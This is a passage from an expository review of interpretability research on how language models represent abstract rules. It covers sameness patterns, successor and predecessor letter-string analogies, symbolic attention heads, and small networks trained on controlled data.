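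This part of the study is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept of "next". The model solved only 7 of the 20 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so it was already doing badly before the letters were shuffled. It solved 3 with symbols, compared with 2 expected from guessing. Each puzzle also came with only one solved example, whereas the prompts in the main analysis had five. In the same model, Opiełka and colleagues found that even verbal concepts grouped by surface features when the prompt had one example and became much more invariant with two. One example may therefore be too few for this method to find any concept.

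The main analysis does not have that problem, but the researchers acknowledge other limits. It can detect only linear representations, in which a concept corresponds roughly to a fixed direction in the model's activity, so it would miss "next" if a model represented it in a more complicated form. The researchers also tested only two models, both from the same family.

The concept vectors for verbal concepts sometimes carried the right concept on prompts that the model answered wrongly. In those cases, the model had apparently recognized that the examples were antonyms but then gave a wrong word, which suggests a failed step rather than a missing rule. However, some prompts may have had more than one good answer.

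### What drives the answer

A representation can be invariant without having much influence on what the model writes. In a follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven concepts in two Llama and two Qwen models. They ranked attention heads once by how consistently each represented a concept across formats, and once by how much patching it affected the answer. In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, they shared only six of their top 100.

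The heads that drove the answer carried information about the format as well as the concept. The researchers showed this with prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in a query such as "salty". They built a function vector, the summed output of the most influential heads, from separate antonym prompts and added it to the model's activity. A function vector built from English prompts made "sweet" more likely. One built from French prompts made pieces of French words more likely, and one built from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of an answer such as "(d)". Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points in all three cases.

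This follow-up did not test "previous" or "next", but it complicates the 2025 study's explanation for poor generalization. If models answer even antonym questions mainly with heads whose activity depends on the format, the lack of an invariant "next" may not explain why symbol puzzles are hard. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the invariant heads detect a concept and pass it to other heads that produce the answer, or are a backup that the model seldom uses.

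### Three stages in a sameness rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that does influence the answer and works on arbitrary material. Taylor Webb, who led the original GPT-3 study and its defence, is one of the authors. They studied two sameness rules. In an ABA pattern the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The items were random tokens, as in this prompt:

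`iac ^ ilege ^ iac`
`ptest ^ yi ^ ptest`
`ks ^ ixe ^`

The answer is `ks`. With two solved examples, Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. Nothing in its training text could have told it that `ks` follows `ixe`, so it had to use the pattern. Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three sets of heads:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, turn tokens into variables. The third item in the first line matches the first item, so these heads mark it as an A, whatever the token is. They do the same in the second line.
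- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, predict the next variable. Both complete lines run A B A, and the last line has reached A B, so the next variable is A.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. In the last line A stands for `ks`, and the model writes `ks`.

The patching experiment behind this account depends on a pair of prompts that have the same answer under different rules. The second prompt swaps the first two items in every line of the first, giving `ilege iac iac`, `yi ptest ptest` and `ixe ks`. It follows the ABB rule, and its answer is also `ks`. The third item in each complete line is the same token in both prompts, but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second.

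The researchers took a head's output at those third items in the ABB prompt and inserted it into the ABA prompt. The tokens there are identical, so nothing should change if the head carries only the token. If it carries the variable, the model should treat the examples as ABB and become more likely to answer `ixe`. Patching a limited set of heads in the early layers had this effect. For the second stage, the researchers patched the end of the prompt, where the model has to predict the answer. For the third, they kept the rule fixed and swapped the tokens in the last line.

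Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero, whereas switching off unimportant heads had a comparable effect only after nearly all of them were off. A simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the first two sets of heads was more than 98% accurate on new tokens. The heads still carried some information about the particular tokens, so they do not handle pure variables, but the part of their activity that marks the rule is almost independent of which tokens are used.

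The same three stages appeared in every Gemma, Qwen and Llama model tested. GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, did poorly on the task at all four sizes and showed no robust sign of the first stage.

This is strong evidence against the claim that these models have no transferable rules. It also suggests a plausible mechanism for why, in behavioural tests, models can still repeat symbols when they fail to find the next one.

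### The same stages in letter strings

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on letter-string analogies with successor and predecessor rules, and again found three stages. Each head's importance for letter strings had a moderate to high correlation with its importance for ABA and ABB. The correlations were lower or negative for word analogies about synonyms and antonyms. The models seem to use the same general arrangement for all three tasks, but with some specialized heads.

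Melissa Wessel looked at the letter strings more closely in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. In Gemma-2 2B, the smallest of her three models, the head with the largest effect in each of the second and third stages was the same for letter strings as for ABA and ABB, but the first stage used different heads. That makes sense if detecting that two letters are neighbours differs from detecting that two tokens are identical, while the later steps are much the same.

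She reports letter-string accuracy for two of the models, as the share of puzzles in which all three letters were right:

| Model | Successor, two examples | Successor, ten examples | Predecessor, two examples | Predecessor, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 89.0% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.4% | 100% | 64.4% | 100% |

Ten examples removed Llama's difficulty with moving backwards, so it was not a fixed inability. Its 98.4% with two examples was also far above the 35% that a model from the same family, almost nine times as large, scored in the ordinary alphabet on Opiełka and colleagues' letter-string test. The prompts and scoring differed, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the gap, but 35% is clearly a poor estimate of what such models can do.

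The findings of the two groups can both be true, because the groups asked different questions. Opiełka and colleagues looked for one representation of "next" that covers weekdays, numbers, letters and positions beside a star, and reported no stable one. The circuit studies looked for heads that make a model follow one letter-string rule instead of another, all within the ordinary alphabet, and reported a working mechanism for successor puzzles. A model could have some heads that do this for letters and others that do it for weekdays.

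The circuit results are also less specific to order than they may seem. In Wessel's puzzles, the successor rule always changes the last letter (a b c → a b d) and the predecessor rule always changes the first (b c d → a c d). A head that distinguishes the two rules might therefore encode only which letter to change, not the direction of the step. Low predecessor scores also left few prompts to analyse. With two examples, one predecessor comparison had only four usable pairs of prompts, and with one example, another comparison had none.

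Sameness and order also differ in the third stage. In an ABA puzzle, the answer is in the last line of the prompt, and the model only has to copy it. When a b c → a b d is applied to d e f, the answer ends in g, which appears nowhere in the puzzle, so the model has to get from f to g using the order it learned in training. Finding the same three stages in ordinary letter strings does not show that the model could instead use an order listed in the prompt.

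The internal evidence is much better for sameness than for order. Researchers have found activity for sameness that is nearly independent of the tokens, and have shown that it changes the answer. They have also found heads for order that affect the answer in one familiar alphabet, but the only search for a representation of order shared by different lists did not find one.

### A working rule behind a low score

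Wessel's main experiment shows that a model can score poorly even when the mechanism for solving a puzzle is present. Gemma-2 2B got 17% of ABA puzzles right with one solved example and 99% with ten. All three stages of the mechanism were already detectable with one example, and mostly the same heads ranked highest at every number of examples. The signal grew as much as eightfold as examples were added.

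She then recorded the output of the symbolic induction heads on prompts with ten examples and patched it into prompts with one. The two prompts followed the same rule but had no tokens in common, so the patch could not have supplied the answer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54%. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same procedure raised it from 60% to 83%, as much as a patch from a prompt that shared the tokens. The later stage could evidently use a rule that one example had not made clear enough.

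Wessel also produced the opposite case, where the rule is present but a later step fails. She gave Gemma a prompt with no examples and added a function vector for the ABA rule, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. When she switched off the retrieval heads with the same vector in place, accuracy fell to 13% because the model could no longer turn the rule into the right token.

This kind of failure would look like a missing rule to anyone who saw only the answers. Whether it happens in shuffled alphabets is unknown, because these experiments used sameness rules. A similar test could take the rule signal from a successor puzzle in the ordinary alphabet and patch it into one in a shuffled alphabet. If the model then answered correctly, it could already look up letters in the shuffled alphabet but had not found the rule. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be looking up the letter,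 though the patch could also fail because the rule signal is tied to the ordinary alphabet.

### Reading an order from the prompt

Language models do have a component suited to reading a new list. Standard induction heads, known before Yang and colleagues described symbolic ones, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. If the prompt lists `# ~ $ {` and the model later processes another `$`, such a head favours `{` as the next token.

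This would help the model extend a sequence but could mislead it in a successor puzzle. After a model has written i j k, an induction head makes it more likely to write l, which follows k in the list, but the answer is m. Predecessor puzzles need the item before a letter, so a head that retrieves the item after it does not help. This pattern fits Lewis and Mitchell's results, in which the early GPT models did about as well as people at extending sequences and worse on most other order rules. The explanation remains a guess, since OpenAI has not published those models' internal numbers.

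Yang and colleagues tested whether their symbolic induction heads were the same as standard induction heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, heads' scores on the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.11). Copying the next item from a list and predicting from an inferred rule therefore seem to depend on different parts of the model. This could explain why some models read a list well when the question names the step but fail when they have to infer the step from an example, although nobody has traced such a failure to these heads.

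### Networks trained from scratch

A published model's training text is too large and varied to show why the model developed a particular mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained their own networks on data they fully controlled. Most of these networks had the design of the smallest GPT-2, with about 90 million parameters. Each prompt contained one example of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two items of a second example, and the network had to supply the third. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had already reported that networks with only two layers can learn such patterns.

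Li and Webb wanted to know whether a network that solved the task had learned the rule or some shortcut. For this they measured a flip rate. They first averaged the network's activity at the third item of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts, and then over 1,000 ABB prompts. The difference between the averages should represent the difference between the rules, because the individual tokens cancel out. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity z at that item to

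z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB)

in every layer, and left the tokens as they were. A network that uses a general representation of the rule should now answer as if the example had been ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which it does.

They varied the number of different tokens in the training data and measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy:

| Training data | Flip rate |
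|---|---|
| 50 tokens, two rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 500 tokens or more, two rules | near 100% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |

All of these networks could do the task on new prompts. Those trained on few tokens used statistics of the individual tokens, while those trained on many represented the rule separately from the tokens. Adding rules had a similar effect to adding tokens, but the ten rules were patterns of five items and the original two were patterns of three, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules.

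A network with a flip rate of zero may still have learned the rule, because the measure would miss a rule represented in a less regular way. Li and Webb therefore also tested the networks' behaviour. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only as A and others only as B. If `tok13` is always an A, any example with `tok13` as its third item must follow the pattern ABA, because the third item in ABB is a B. A network can then identify the pattern from that one token without comparing it with the others.

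At test time, Li and Webb reversed the roles. `tok13` appeared only as a B, so as a third item it indicated ABB, and a network would pick the wrong rule if it relied on the old association instead of comparing the items. When every token had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test prompts but failed the reversed ones. Networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens passed both tests, however many tokens had fixed roles. Training is presumably less likely to make a network memorize each token's role when there are so many tokens.

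In the reversed test, as in a shuffled alphabet, the rule stays the same but an association that used to give the right answer now gives a wrong one. Ordinary text resembles Li and Webb's most restrictive training data in one respect, because d nearly always follows c when letters are listed in order. A model can continue the alphabet by learning 25 such pairs, without any general idea of "next". By contrast, text contains repeated words, names and numbers of every kind. This difference would explain why models represent sameness more generally than order, but that is an extrapolation, since all ten of Li and Webb's rules are sameness rules.

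The solution also depended on how long a network trained. Networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task by the statistical route, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. With 50 tokens, this took about six and a half times as long as reaching high accuracy. A much smaller network, with half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the same task, perhaps because it had no capacity for the statistical route. Different solutions can therefore produce the same score, both in different networks and in one network at different points in training.

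The design of the network mattered less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A simpler network with no attention heads reached 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task. These results suggest that the transformer is neither especially prone to shortcuts nor especially good at avoiding them.

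It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models. The small networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds of head that Yang and colleagues had found. Instead, these networks applied the rule by gradually transforming the activity at the end of the prompt until the right token could be read out. Large models also train on mixed text for much longer, and companies then adjust them further, so they may pass through the statistical phase at different times for different rules.

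Li and Webb's second task comes closer to looking up a letter in a new alphabet. In a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", each name is followed by its paired word, and the network has to supply the word for the last name, "tall". The names and words were arbitrary tokens with new pairings in each prompt, so the network had to find the earlier "Bob" and return what came after it. Networks learned to do this by linking each pair internally. The same kind of flip test worked on 100% of prompts when any token could be a name or a word, but on only 44% when each token had a fixed role in training.

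So a small network can learn to use pairings it has just been given, if its training is suitably varied. But the network did not have to infer from an example that the relevant relation is "the one after" and then apply it to a different item. Li and Webb's method could test that too. One set of networks would train on prompts that each introduce a new order, and another on prompts that always use the same order. Both sets would then be tested on successor and predecessor puzzles in orders they had never seen.
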